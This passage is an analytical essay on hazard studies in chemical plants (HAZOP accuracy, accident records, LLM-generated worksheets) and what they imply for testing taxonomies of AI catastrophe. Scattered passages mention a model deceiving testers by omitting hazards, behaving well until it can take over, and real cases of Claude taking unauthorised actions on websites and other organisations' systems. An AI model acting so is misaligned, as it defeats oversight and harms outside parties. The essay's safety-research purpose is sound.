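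The teams could also work from different descriptions of the system. Stålhane and Sindre (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, asked non-experts to find hazards in a simple control system. Diagrams worked better for hazards in peripheral equipment, while written descriptions worked as well or better for all other hazards. One team might therefore use a diagram of the AI release process and the other a written account of a typical release.

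Before they began, the teams would need a rule for deciding when two entries describe the same hazard. If one team listed "the test understates the model's ability" and the other listed "testers ran short of computing time", the entries might match, or the second might be only one cause of the first. Such differences would be easier to see if the teams wrote out the hazard, triggering event, intermediate events and harm for each pathway. The company could then report estimates from both strict and generous matching.

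The study's boundary would also need to vary between teams. If both teams receive a diagram that ends at the company's own release decision, they may agree closely and still miss a rival that copies the model or a government that comes to depend on it. Giving one team a wider diagram would probably reduce the overlap between their findings and make the capture-recapture estimate less meaningful, but would give the company a better chance of finding those pathways.

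## What hazard studies missed in chemical plants

Two teams can agree closely and both be wrong, so a harder test of a hazard study is to compare it with what later goes wrong in the real system. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, but chemical plants have had many accidents, and researchers have been comparing them with hazard studies since the 1980s.

### Hazard studies against accident records

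In the dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas measured the reliability, coverage and validity of HAZOP and of work safety analysis, in which the analyst looks for dangers in each step of a worker's job. Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP's coverage was 89% and its validity was 71%.

Hazard studies missed some accidents partly because an accident can start outside HAZOP's intended scope, or from something that every method missed. Even accident records are incomplete, because a system can be retired without having had every accident it could have had. Rare accidents are the most likely to be missing from the records, and most catastrophes are rare.

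Suokas traced many of the omissions to how people search for hazards with HAZOP and work safety analysis. Both methods are closer to rules of thumb than to algorithms, which give the same answer whoever runs them. The methods direct people's attention to a part of the system, and what people then notice depends on what they know.

In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) used a larger set of accidents. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from the FACTS data bank. They considered four methods: HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for mistakes operators could make at each step of a procedure) and the management oversight and risk tree (a large chart of ways an organisation can fail to control its hazards). They then judged which contributors to these incidents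 an analysis of the whole plant would have identified.

| Kind of contributor | Share that the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

Hindsight probably made these shares too high. They are judgements about studies that nobody carried out, made by assessors who already knew how each incident had happened. That knowledge makes a cause look easier to foresee. If an operator opened the wrong valve because two labels were swapped, an assessor can readily agree that action error analysis would have raised the possibility. But a team meeting two years before the accident would have had hundreds of valves to consider in limited time.

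There may also be a bias in the other direction. If a plant had already done a hazard study and fixed the hazards it found, its remaining accidents would come from hazards that are harder than average to identify. It is unclear which bias was larger, but hindsight could affect the judgement of all 69 incidents, while the second bias applies only to incidents at plants that had done such studies.

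The order of the three groups is more trustworthy than the exact shares, because hindsight affects all three. But the management figure also depends on how strict the assessors were. They expected the methods to cover management and information mostly in general terms and less often to identify the specific failing behind an incident. For example, a study might mention "inadequate training" without anyone noticing that the night shift had never practised an emergency shutdown.

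The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state. Buncefield, with its missing padlock and stuck gauge, involved at least two of these.

A study can miss many contributors and still prevent accidents. Suppose an accident has five contributors and a study has an independent 55% chance of identifying each one. It will identify all five only 5% of the time, but it will identify at least one 98% of the time, and removing one may be enough to prevent the accident. If the chance is 33% for each, the rate for management and information contributors, the study will identify at least one about 86% of the time. These figures would be lower if the contributors shared a cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, because the team would tend to miss them together.

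All of these percentages count hazards or contributors regardless of size. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, a study of a new unit at a Danish chemical company, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) distinguished two meanings of completeness, the share of risk sources that an analysis finds and the share of expected loss that those sources account for. If a team finds 95 of 100 hazards but the other five account for half of the expected loss, its study is 95% complete in the first sense and 50% complete in the second. The second sense matters more for catastrophes, but it is much harder to measure because the analyst has to know how bad the missing hazards are.

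### The record of the US Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates serious chemical accidents. Kaszniak, then on its staff, drew on its investigations in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009). American regulations have required hazard analyses for certain highly hazardous processes since the early 1990s, and many companies did them voluntarily before that. Kaszniak found that companies still misapplied the methods, leaving some hazards undetected and others unappreciated. The unappreciated hazards may well have been on the companies' lists already, in which case longer lists would not have helped.

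In 2016 Paul Baybutt analysed 68 investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). According to Primatech's summary, *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016), the most frequent problems were with non-routine work, safeguards, the siting of hazardous equipment, and procedures, followed by maintenance, process changes and previous incidents. Each problem occurred in 13% to 64% of the incidents. The average incident involved five problems and one involved 13. There was little sign that any of the problems were becoming rarer.

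Only about 40% of those incidents occurred in processes covered by the main American process safety regulations, so some of the other processes may have had no hazard study. The CSB also investigates only selected accidents, so Baybutt's percentages don't measure how often a typical hazard study fails.

A later analysis, *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021), put less emphasis on hazard studies. It examined 79 incidents from 2010 to 2019, using CSB reports and companies' internal data. Investigators most often cited design, preventive maintenance and safeguards as factors. Missing or inadequate hazard analysis, which was counted separately, was not among the top three.

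Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, estimated that an adequate hazard and operability study (HAZOP) would have revealed 70% of the design errors in a database of 1,000 major incidents. Duguid judged that HAZOP was absent or unsatisfactory in 38% of the incidents, and that 45% occurred when the plant was not in normal operation.

| Period | HAZOP absent or unsatisfactory | Plant not in normal operation |
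|---|---|---|
| 1940–1969 | 60% | 37% |
| 1970–1979 | 40% | 50% |
| 1980–1989 | 37% | 47% |
| 1990–1999 | 33% | 42% |
| 2000–2005 | 27% | 47% |

The first row needs care because HAZOP didn't exist for most of that period. The later fall in the middle column is encouraging, but it could mean that studies improved or only that more plants had one. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, the share fell from 40% to 15% in the petroleum industry, but only from 45% to 43% in the chemical industry. Duguid takes this contrast as a sign of how effective HAZOP can be. That is reasonable, but the two industries differ in other ways. For example, runaway reactions are a serious problem in chemical plants but not in refineries.

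### Why the same things go missing

Baybutt later sorted the obstacles to a complete study into three groups: the limits of the methods, the behaviour of people in the meetings, and poor quality control (Primatech, *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA*, 2018). PHA, or process hazard analysis, is the American term for HAZOP and similar studies. These obstacles help explain why the studies keep missing certain kinds of accident.

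Start-up, shutdown and maintenance are the clearest case of what hazard studies missed. Duguid's last column shows no lasting improvement in 60 years. The design intent usually describes a plant running steadily. During a start-up, a tank that should be half full in steady running may be empty, so "low level" is not a deviation. Staff may also have switched off an alarm that would otherwise sound continuously, so the study can't count it as a safeguard. The team would have to go through the guidewords again for each state of the plant, and it may not have time. In the Danish study, Taylor and his colleagues analysed every step of normal production but left out repair and maintenance.

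Some consultants estimate a much larger gap than the accident data alone would suggest. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, state that most hazard analyses address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. A larger gap is plausible, but calculating such a percentage requires a count of all the hazards, including those nobody found, so the figure is best read as a strong professional opinion. Consultants who offer better studies also have a commercial reason to think poorly of existing ones.

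Teams also define the scope of a study too narrowly. In Duguid's database, a third of the major petroleum incidents happened in storage, and Duguid concluded that companies had focused too much on the process units and too little on everything around them. A tank farm looks simple next to a refinery, so teams may be tempted to study it last or not at all.

Sometimes a team thinks of an event but dismisses it as not credible, or lists it with the wrong consequence. Buncefield is an example of the second error. Anyone who applies the guideword MORE to the level in a petrol tank will think of an overflow, and the depot had two devices to prevent one. But before 2005, British planners treated a large pool fire, in which spilled fuel burns on the ground, as the worst credible accident at such a depot. Few people expected a cloud of petrol vapour in the open air to explode with such force. A worksheet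 that listed "overflow" as the deviation and "pool fire" as the consequence would have looked complete.

Safety engineers call the Buncefield explosion an *atypical scenario*, meaning one that can happen but that the usual analysis of such a site leaves out. Such a scenario may have happened before. Overfilled petrol tanks had already led to vapour cloud explosions in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and in Naples in 1985. A team that had looked up accidents at other depots could have corrected the row using physics that was already known.

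Baybutt's review and AIChE's *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks*, a 2025 list of ten common faults in hazard analyses, both describe failure to use earlier incidents as a problem. The AIChE list also includes stopping the analysis at "overpressurization" and failing to consider every way a hazardous material could escape. Both of these faults resemble the incomplete row for Buncefield.

A hazard study can't prevent an accident if nobody acts on its findings. *HAZOP Horror Stories webinar 21st January 2026 Summary* (2026), from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, describes incidents that a HAZOP had identified but the company had not properly dealt with. In a comparison of accidents with worksheets, these hazards would count as found, although the accidents still happened. The summary also mentions rushed schedules, inexperienced teams and too much faith in safeguards.

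### Remedies and their measured effect

The obvious remedy is to use several methods. Suokas and Pyy recommended adding detailed analyses of important human activities to any study of a whole plant. Suokas's earlier coverage figure roughly indicates the benefit, because other methods found the 11% of hazards within HAZOP's scope that the HAZOPs had missed. Methods with a different scope could find more hazards.

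The extra work can be modest for a small plant. On the Danish distillation unit, the HAZOP took 36 person-hours of meetings and the action error analysis took another 24. The engineers also spent about ten days on problems outside the meetings. Even so, they overlooked the need for some of the safety equipment in the initial analysis, and added it only after checks during commissioning, when they were preparing the unit for use.

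Repeating the same method brings smaller gains each time. At ExxonMobil's refinery and chemical site at Fawley in England, teams periodically redo each unit's HAZOP. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that each repetition revealed substantially fewer medium and high risks. This could mean that few such risks remained, or that HAZOP kept missing the same ones.

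ExxonMobil responded by alternating full HAZOPs with shorter reviews of what had changed since the last one. In one of these shorter reviews at Fawley, the team looked at the records of an alarm for high liquid level in a tower. A similar tower had overfilled during a start-up at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and caused an explosion.

The alarm had gone off 14 times since the previous risk assessment, a sharp increase. An unreliable steam supply now caused two or three unplanned shutdowns a year, and each restart risked overfilling the tower. Staff had also cut tests of the alarm from several a year to one every three or four years. The team concluded that the dangerous situation arose about ten times as often as the earlier assessment had assumed. That raised the risk to medium, and because the unit had eight similar towers, the team recorded eight medium risks.

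The previous HAZOP had already identified overfilling as a hazard, but it lacked the current frequency of restarts, which no drawing of the tower could have shown. The Fawley results show how operating data can change an assessment even when the list of hazards stays the same. Kenny works for ExxonMobil, and the results come from only two of the shorter reviews, so they don't show that such reviews generally find more than a HAZOP does.

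Accidents at other sites can help in a similar way. Duguid found that nine of 45 types of physical cause played a part in 83% of the incidents, so a short checklist based on past accidents would be relevant to most of them. For less common accidents, Pasman and Rogers's *HAZOP* describes DyPASI, a procedure in which analysts search accident databases for events that fit the conditions at their site and add them to a bow-tie diagram. DyPASI was designed for atypical scenarios and would suit a case like Buncefield, where the relevant accidents were already on record, but it can't find a type of accident that has never happened.

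There is much less evidence about whether these remedies reduce accidents. A company that improves its hazard studies often improves its training and maintenance too, and major accidents at any one site are too rare to separate the effects. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, reviewed 30 years of attempts to improve HAZOP and FMEA. They still saw significant problems with the quality of human imagination, the coverage of different operating modes and the effort required.

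### Programs and language models

Engineers have been trying since the 1970s to automate HAZOP with programs, which don't get tired as people do. Many of these programs use rules such as "a blocked pipe causes low flow downstream" to trace each deviation through a model of the plant. Others reuse earlier analyses. One Chinese system for petrochemical plants draws on more than 900 past cases.

Pasman and Rogers report mixed results for hazard identification programs. Reviewers judged only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios from a program called HAZID correct and useful. Other developers claimed much better performance, and one system for pharmaceutical plants cut the time needed by about half. But nobody had organised a trial in which all the programs analysed the same plant, so their results are hard to compare. Trevor Kletz, an ICI engineer who was there when HAZOP began, admired some of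 the programs but warned that a team member may know of a dangerous condition that doesn't appear on the plant's diagram.

Automated HAZOP programs seem to work best as a supplement to manual work. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) reviewed more than 30 years of using them, including several full-scale validation studies. Taylor found that combining them with manual work significantly improved the quality of HAZOPs and saved a limited but valuable amount of effort. Taylor had long used the methods being assessed, but the conclusions are fairly restrained.

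Language models could avoid much of the work of building such a program because they don't need hand-written rules. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same plant diagram and instructions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini. Each model produced complete worksheets, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

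All four models scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid when the researchers judged them by meaning. Gemini wrote the most, averaging 34.3 scenarios per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, somebody would have to separate about 13 valid scenarios from 21 invalid ones. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check something, when a physical device might work better.

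GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models in late 2026 are far more capable, so the share of valid scenarios may already be out of date. The difference between the two scores remains useful because it shows that a worksheet can use an expert's vocabulary and still describe the plant incorrectly. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the scenarios are valid.

In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) gave an AI model more elaborate instructions, with worked examples and several stages of reasoning, for analysing a portable system that produces water. Experts on the system reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers present the model as an aid to the early stages of a study and advise caution about relying on it beyond them. *SAFARI* (2026) addresses the lack of a common test, but for vehicles rather than chemical plants. It gives several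 frontier models the same tasks, drawn from real industrial hazard analyses, in which they describe hazardous events and rate their risk.

Using a language model to help fill in the worksheets could make it practical to repeat a study for every new version of an AI model, which would be too slow with a human team alone. However, a language model that learned about AI risk from the published lists will tend to repeat their omissions. If it is also the model under study, or a close relative of it, it could deceive its testers by leaving a hazard off the worksheet.

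### What carries over to AI

A HAZOP team at a chemical plant has advantages that people studying AI mostly lack. It has a drawing that shows every pipe and valve, and decades of accidents at similar plants to learn from. The physics is understood well enough that an engineer can work out where the pressure will rise if a valve closes. Even so, Suokas and Pyy's assessors, who had the benefit of hindsight, thought the methods would identify only about half of the contributors. A first HAZOP of an AI company is unlikely to do better.

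AI is easier to test than a chemical plant in some ways. Software can record every step of a test, and testers can repeat the test thousands of times, whereas overfilling a petrol tank to see how far the vapour spreads would be too dangerous. Hazard studies might work about as well for the testing software and the release system, which engineers can draw and experiment on, as they do for the physical parts of a plant.

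Many of the AI pathways in the earlier examples depend on people and organisations, the area where the Finnish results were worst. For example, testers run short of time, managers misread a score, or a company shortens its tests because a rival did. Misdiagnosis of the state of the process, one of the three hardest contributors to identify, is very close to what happens when a model scores below its true ability on a test. Setting a threshold too high is a design error, another of the three.

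Suppose that 10% of the contributors to AI pathways are physical, 40% are human and 50% concern management and information. The Finnish shares would give 0.1 × 66 + 0.4 × 49 + 0.5 × 33, or about 43%, compared with 55% for the plants. The 43% is not a forecast, because the mix is invented and the shares come from judgements made in the 1980s about other systems. But any other mix with a smaller physical share and a larger managerial one would also lower the figure.

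The Finnish study predates STPA, which pays particular attention to feedback, mistaken beliefs and management, so STPA might well find some of the contributors that the four older methods missed. Assessors could test this by repeating the study with STPA on the same kinds of incident. To reduce hindsight bias, they could give the analysts only a description of the plant and compare the results with the accident reports afterwards.

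The reasons for omissions probably apply to AI better than the percentages do, because they have little to do with chemistry. An AI company has equivalents of start-up and maintenance. Staff may restore an old version of a model after a fault, give a contractor temporary access, or switch off monitoring to upgrade it. A HAZOP based on the normal release process would miss all of these. The team could list the unusual states first and apply the guidewords to each.

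The Buncefield error is just as easy to make with AI. A team might list a model reaching the internet during a test as a deviation, but write only "the test result is invalid" under consequences and miss the possibility that the model might attack another company's computers. Asking what the worst outcome would be if every safeguard failed could help, as long as the team doesn't reject the answer because it has never seen such a thing happen.

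AI companies also have much less time to learn. Petroleum companies took about three decades to make missing or poor HAZOPs a much less common factor in major accidents, and they had many such accidents in that time. The chemical industry hardly improved over the same period, although it had the same method and its own long record of accidents.

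## Testing an AI taxonomy against incidents, other taxonomies and independent coders

Suokas and Pyy could judge hazard studies against 69 real incidents. Nobody can do the same for a taxonomy of AI catastrophe, but its makers can already run weaker tests. They can compare it with other taxonomies, try to sort real incidents with it, or check whether two people sort the same items the same way. Researchers have tried all three tests on taxonomies of more ordinary AI risks.

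### Comparison with other taxonomies

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, built a taxonomy of the risks of AI agents at work. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate 8,356 risk scenarios from descriptions of 2,078 tasks in 209 jobs and a framework of how agents, their goals, their surroundings and human workers affect one another. They added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study that tested live AI agents. They then sorted the scenarios, incidents and failures with an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, adding categories for recurring themes that didn't fit. The final taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

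They then looked for a full or partial match for each of the 15 categories in ten earlier classifications, including TASRA and the AI Risk Repository. Nine of the ten had a full match for discrimination by agents, only two had one for manipulation by an agent, and none had one for operational failures or strategic failures.

This is good evidence that the new taxonomy contains things the others lack. To find out whether it omits anything they cover, someone would have to try to place each of their categories among the 15.

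A taxonomy could pass that check too and still be far from complete. Suppose there are 100 real dangers and the ten earlier lists together name 60. A taxonomy that covers every entry on those lists is known to cover only those 60 dangers. Adding an eleventh list may not help much, because the makers of AI taxonomies borrow heavily from one another.

In the workplace study, none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under "geopolitical and security risks", a category that exists only because some of the real incidents required it. The model had started from job descriptions, so most of its scenarios were about things that go wrong in jobs, and only 34 concerned the functioning of society. Generating more scenarios the same way would probably not have filled this gap.

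A broad category can also make coverage look better than it is. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers each to sort five scenarios using three taxonomies, with the option of answering "no good fit". The workers found a category at least 96% of the time with each taxonomy. But when they used the repository's seven domains, 52% of their choices went to a single one, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A report that a taxonomy covers 97% of cases should also state how many of them fell into the largest category.

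The researchers checked for overlap by measuring how similar the category definitions were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average across all pairs was 0.24, but an average can hide a duplicate. Fifteen categories form 105 pairs, and if 104 of them scored 0.23 and one scored 0.95, the average would still be 0.24. Low similarity also doesn't rule out overlap, because categories with very different definitions, such as "cyberattack" and "power failure", can apply to the same pathway.

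### Comparison with real incidents

Incidents, at least, come from outside the risk literature. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face. They compared these with 967 risks from the AI Risk Repository, which represent researchers' concerns, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. The table shows the share of each source that fell into five of the repository's seven domains.

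| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The other two domains, discrimination and failures of the AI system itself, made up 81% of the developers' risks and 51% of the incidents. The developers' figures need some caution, because about 85% of the risk sections in the model cards had no substantive content. Most of those still contained the unedited template.

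Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts underestimate fraud and misinformation, which depend on how people behave. The repository already has categories for both, so the finding concerns how much emphasis they receive. Past incidents would be a poor guide to how much emphasis catastrophes should receive, because incident counts favor everyday harms such as fraud over an AI takeover, which might happen only once. "AI pursuing its own goals" accounted for less than 1% of the 869 incidents, or at most eight. Rao and colleagues reason similarly about slow social harms, which take longer to appear and get less news coverage, and they regard the researchers' interest in these harms as forward-looking.

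An incident that fits no category reveals a gap in the taxonomy, but a category with no incidents isn't necessarily useless, because it may describe events that haven't happened yet.

Sorting incidents into a taxonomy can reveal gaps only if the coders can answer that nothing fits. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 entries from a taxonomy of security risks, or marked them "out of scope". A biased hiring tool, for example, is out of scope because it does harm but isn't a security flaw in a language model. The study also recorded which pairs of entries the models confused, which shows where the definitions need work. However, 95% of the incidents came from databases of security flaws, so a good overall fit would be little evidence that the taxonomy covers other kinds of harm.

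Incidents are also a weaker test of a taxonomy if its makers had already seen them. For *CORTEX* (2025), researchers sorted more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database by hand into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. They placed every incident in a group, but they did the sorting while developing the taxonomy, so they could have adjusted the groups until everything fitted.

A fairer test would fix the taxonomy first and then apply it to later incidents. The AI Incident Database grew from 869 incidents in January 2025 to 1,366 in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Someone could test a taxonomy from January 2025 on the 497 added incidents, leaving out any that happened before that date. Some taxonomies might fit the new incidents poorly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points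 out that a taxonomy based on the technologies in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Sorting incidents by cause is harder than sorting them by harm, because outsiders rarely know the cause. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system was clearly meant to translate, but an expert can only guess whether it failed because it had seen too little Arabic or for some other reason. Their method therefore requires annotators to mark each label as "known" or "potential". In an earlier version of the paper, from 2022, which covered 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". A taxonomy based on the first step that failed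 would face the same difficulty with news reports, though much less with a company's own records.

### Agreement between coders

If two people put the same pathway in different categories, any totals based on those categories depend on who did the sorting. The usual test is to have two coders sort the same items separately. Some of their agreement will be luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

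κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 100 pathways into "misuse" and "accident", and each calls 90 of them accidents. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90 pathways, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had used the two categories equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80.

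Some published agreement scores for AI taxonomies are very high. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), two coders averaged 0.94 on 65 cases. They had already worked through 132 other cases together and resolved every disagreement through discussion. Their score shows that people can learn to apply the taxonomy consistently, but coders who have only the written definitions might agree less.

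*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), on measurement failures in AI systems, came closer to testing its classes with a stranger. An outside engineer received six definitions and 20 incident descriptions, and chose the same class as the author every time, for a kappa of 1. Twenty incidents is a small sample, and two people who would agree on only 86% of all incidents would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. The result is still good, because even 86% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.82 here.

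The engineer was not entirely independent, though, having worked in the author's specialty and written a paper that the author cites. Two of the incidents involved invented legal advice or citations, which fit one class by mechanism and another by consequence. Both coders classified them by consequence. Specialists may share an unwritten habit like this, and a coder from another field might have classified them by mechanism.

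*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports less impressive results. People judging incidents averaged a kappa of 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. A language model agreed with the people slightly better than they agreed with one another. This can happen if each person makes different mistakes, but there were too few coders to be sure. The model and one person had a perfect kappa of 1.0, which the researchers distrusted because that person might have seen the model's labels.

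For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders double-checked a random sample of 150 from 1,331 incidents involving children. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed. This fits what Pittaras and McGregor found about causes.

Raters seem to agree even less about how severe a danger is. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared an author's labels for 18 software defects with labels from language models. Kappa was 0.80 for category and 0.46 for severity, although with so few defects the severity figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. In *Farsight* (2024), seven people rated 895 possible harms from AI applications, and their average kappas were barely better than chance, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

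None of these taxonomies deals with catastrophe. Catastrophe pathways would be easier to code in one respect, since they are written descriptions that can include every step, whereas news reports leave out much of what happened. But a pathway that combines a bad test, commercial pressure and a criminal gang gives coders more to disagree about than most incidents do. Even ordinary risks can fit more than one category. Slattery and colleagues give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which belongs under both misinformation and malicious use. When Rao's group had a language model sort the repository's risks again, it agreed with the human coders 83% of the time, and many of the disagreements were about risks that could reasonably go in either category.

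A taxonomy's makers can also raise kappa easily by merging categories, which makes the taxonomy less informative. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional support conversations, reports an average kappa of 0.63 when AI coders used ten categories and 0.72 after the researchers merged these into three. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether incident categories can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Makers should therefore report kappa for the finest categories they expect people to use.

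### Two teams that have read the same papers

Coders can only sort pathways that someone has already found. To estimate how many are missing, two teams can search separately and apply the capture-recapture formula, which estimates the total by multiplying the sizes of their lists and dividing by the number of pathways on both. They then subtract the pathways already found. With AI catastrophe, the most likely problem is that both teams have read the same papers, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

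Suppose that 100 pathways exist and 50 of them are well known. Two teams each find 40, all from the well-known 50.

1. Each team has found 80% of the well-known pathways, so they share about 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32.
2. The formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 32 = 50.
3. Together the teams have found 40 + 40 − 32 = 48, so they conclude that two pathways are missing.
4. In fact 52 are missing.

Searching more thoroughly doesn't improve the estimate. If each team finds 45 of the well-known pathways, they will share about 40.5, and the estimate will again be 50. The formula correctly estimates the number of pathways in the literature, but the teams wanted to know how many there are in total.

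A third team, even a small one, could improve the estimate a great deal. Suppose it has never read about AI risk, is equally likely to find any of the 100 pathways, and finds only 20. The first team's list contains 40% of all the pathways, so about eight of the 20 will be on it, and the formula gives 40 × 20 / 8 = 100, the right answer. The formula works here because only one of the two teams has to be equally likely to find every pathway. No real team would be, since outsiders also think of the obvious dangers first, and many of them have seen the same films about AI. But 20 pathways from people with different reading may still improve the estimate more than another 40 from AI safety researchers.

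Teams that use a language model to generate ideas also share its training data. In the workplace study, 45 workers rated a sample of the generated scenarios as moderately original, about 3 out of 5. A second model, from a different company, rated the full set 1.8. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the second model recognised patterns from its own training data. If so, even teams that use different models may not be searching independently.

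The teams can check for this before using the formula by removing from both lists every pathway that already appears in the published literature. In the example above, nothing would be left on either of the first two lists, so the teams would know that their close agreement was no evidence of completeness.

### Precursors in place of catastrophes

None of these tests includes a catastrophe. The nearest substitutes are precursors, which stop short of the final harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several possible examples. Claude, the company's AI model, took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, both during tests and while staff were using it. The effects were minimal, and Anthropic considered the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

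Near misses are useful test cases because they really happened, so they can reveal a gap that every taxonomy author has overlooked. They are also far more common than disasters, and they occur while there is still time to make changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically for this reason, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

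A test could work like this:

1. Choose the precursors by a fixed rule, such as everything that the leading AI companies disclosed in one year.
2. For each one, write down what might have followed if the remaining safeguards had failed.
3. Have coders who did not build the taxonomy place each of these pathways in it.
4. Count the pathways that fit nowhere, or only in a catch-all category.

The small taxonomy from the guideword exercise would fail. Its four categories all concern the test report that reaches the managers, so none covers what a model does to an outside website during the test.

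The second step again requires imagination, because a precursor ends before the catastrophe. One analyst might imagine an unwanted action on a website leading to a model that spreads across the internet, while another might imagine it leading to an embarrassing apology. Analysts can also repeat the Buncefield error of recording too mild a consequence, especially when the real case ended harmlessly.

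A more serious objection is that precursors favour pathways with visible early steps. A model that breaks into a website leaves a record, but a model that behaves well until it can take over does not, nor does a society that gradually loses the ability to manage without AI. In the workplace study, erosion of people's abilities made up 21% of the generated scenarios, and most of these involved workers who no longer questioned what the agent produced. Overreliance and loss of human agency together made up only 2% of the incidents in Rao's comparison. Neither figure measures how often this happens, and the categories differ somewhat, but we would expect a large gap if news reports miss gradual harm. Correcting a taxonomy only with precursors would improve its descriptions of break-ins and escapes, but not of pathways that lack visible early steps.

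The number of precursors found also depends on who looks for them and how. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of test records that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but missed a fourth. A much larger search then found the same four and no others as severe. That is reassuring, although Claude did part of the reviewing, and a model might overlook in another model's behaviour what it would overlook in its own. Automated monitoring has gaps elsewhere too, as Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

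Reporting laws affect which incidents outsiders see. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. A researcher who relied on European reports would therefore have fewer such precursors to study.

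Slow pathways could also have precursors if someone decided in advance what to measure. A regulator could record each year how many hospitals can run for a day without AI, and a steady fall would be as much a precursor as an escape from a sandbox. But someone has to think of a pathway before choosing how to measure it, so these measurements can be used to confirm a category more easily than to find a missing one.

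### Held-back scenarios and historical analogies

A taxonomy can also be tested on scenarios that its makers have never seen. One group writes the scenarios and seals them, another builds the taxonomy, and coders then try to place each scenario in it. La Malfa's group did a version of this by having the 26 workers sort scenarios from a pool that the researchers had set aside when building the taxonomy.

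Some of those scenarios were real incidents, but others came from the same generator that had supplied most of the material for the taxonomy. This makes the test easier because those scenarios probably resemble that material. For a taxonomy of catastrophes, the people who write the test scenarios should have different backgrounds from the people who built the taxonomy, and perhaps novelists and military planners would be better choices than more AI researchers.

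If coders find an informative place for all of 60 sealed scenarios, the taxonomy probably covers at least 95% of the scenarios that such writers would produce, because with 95% coverage coders would place all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). This test doesn't measure coverage of scenarios that the writers could not have imagined, and Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events as an open problem.

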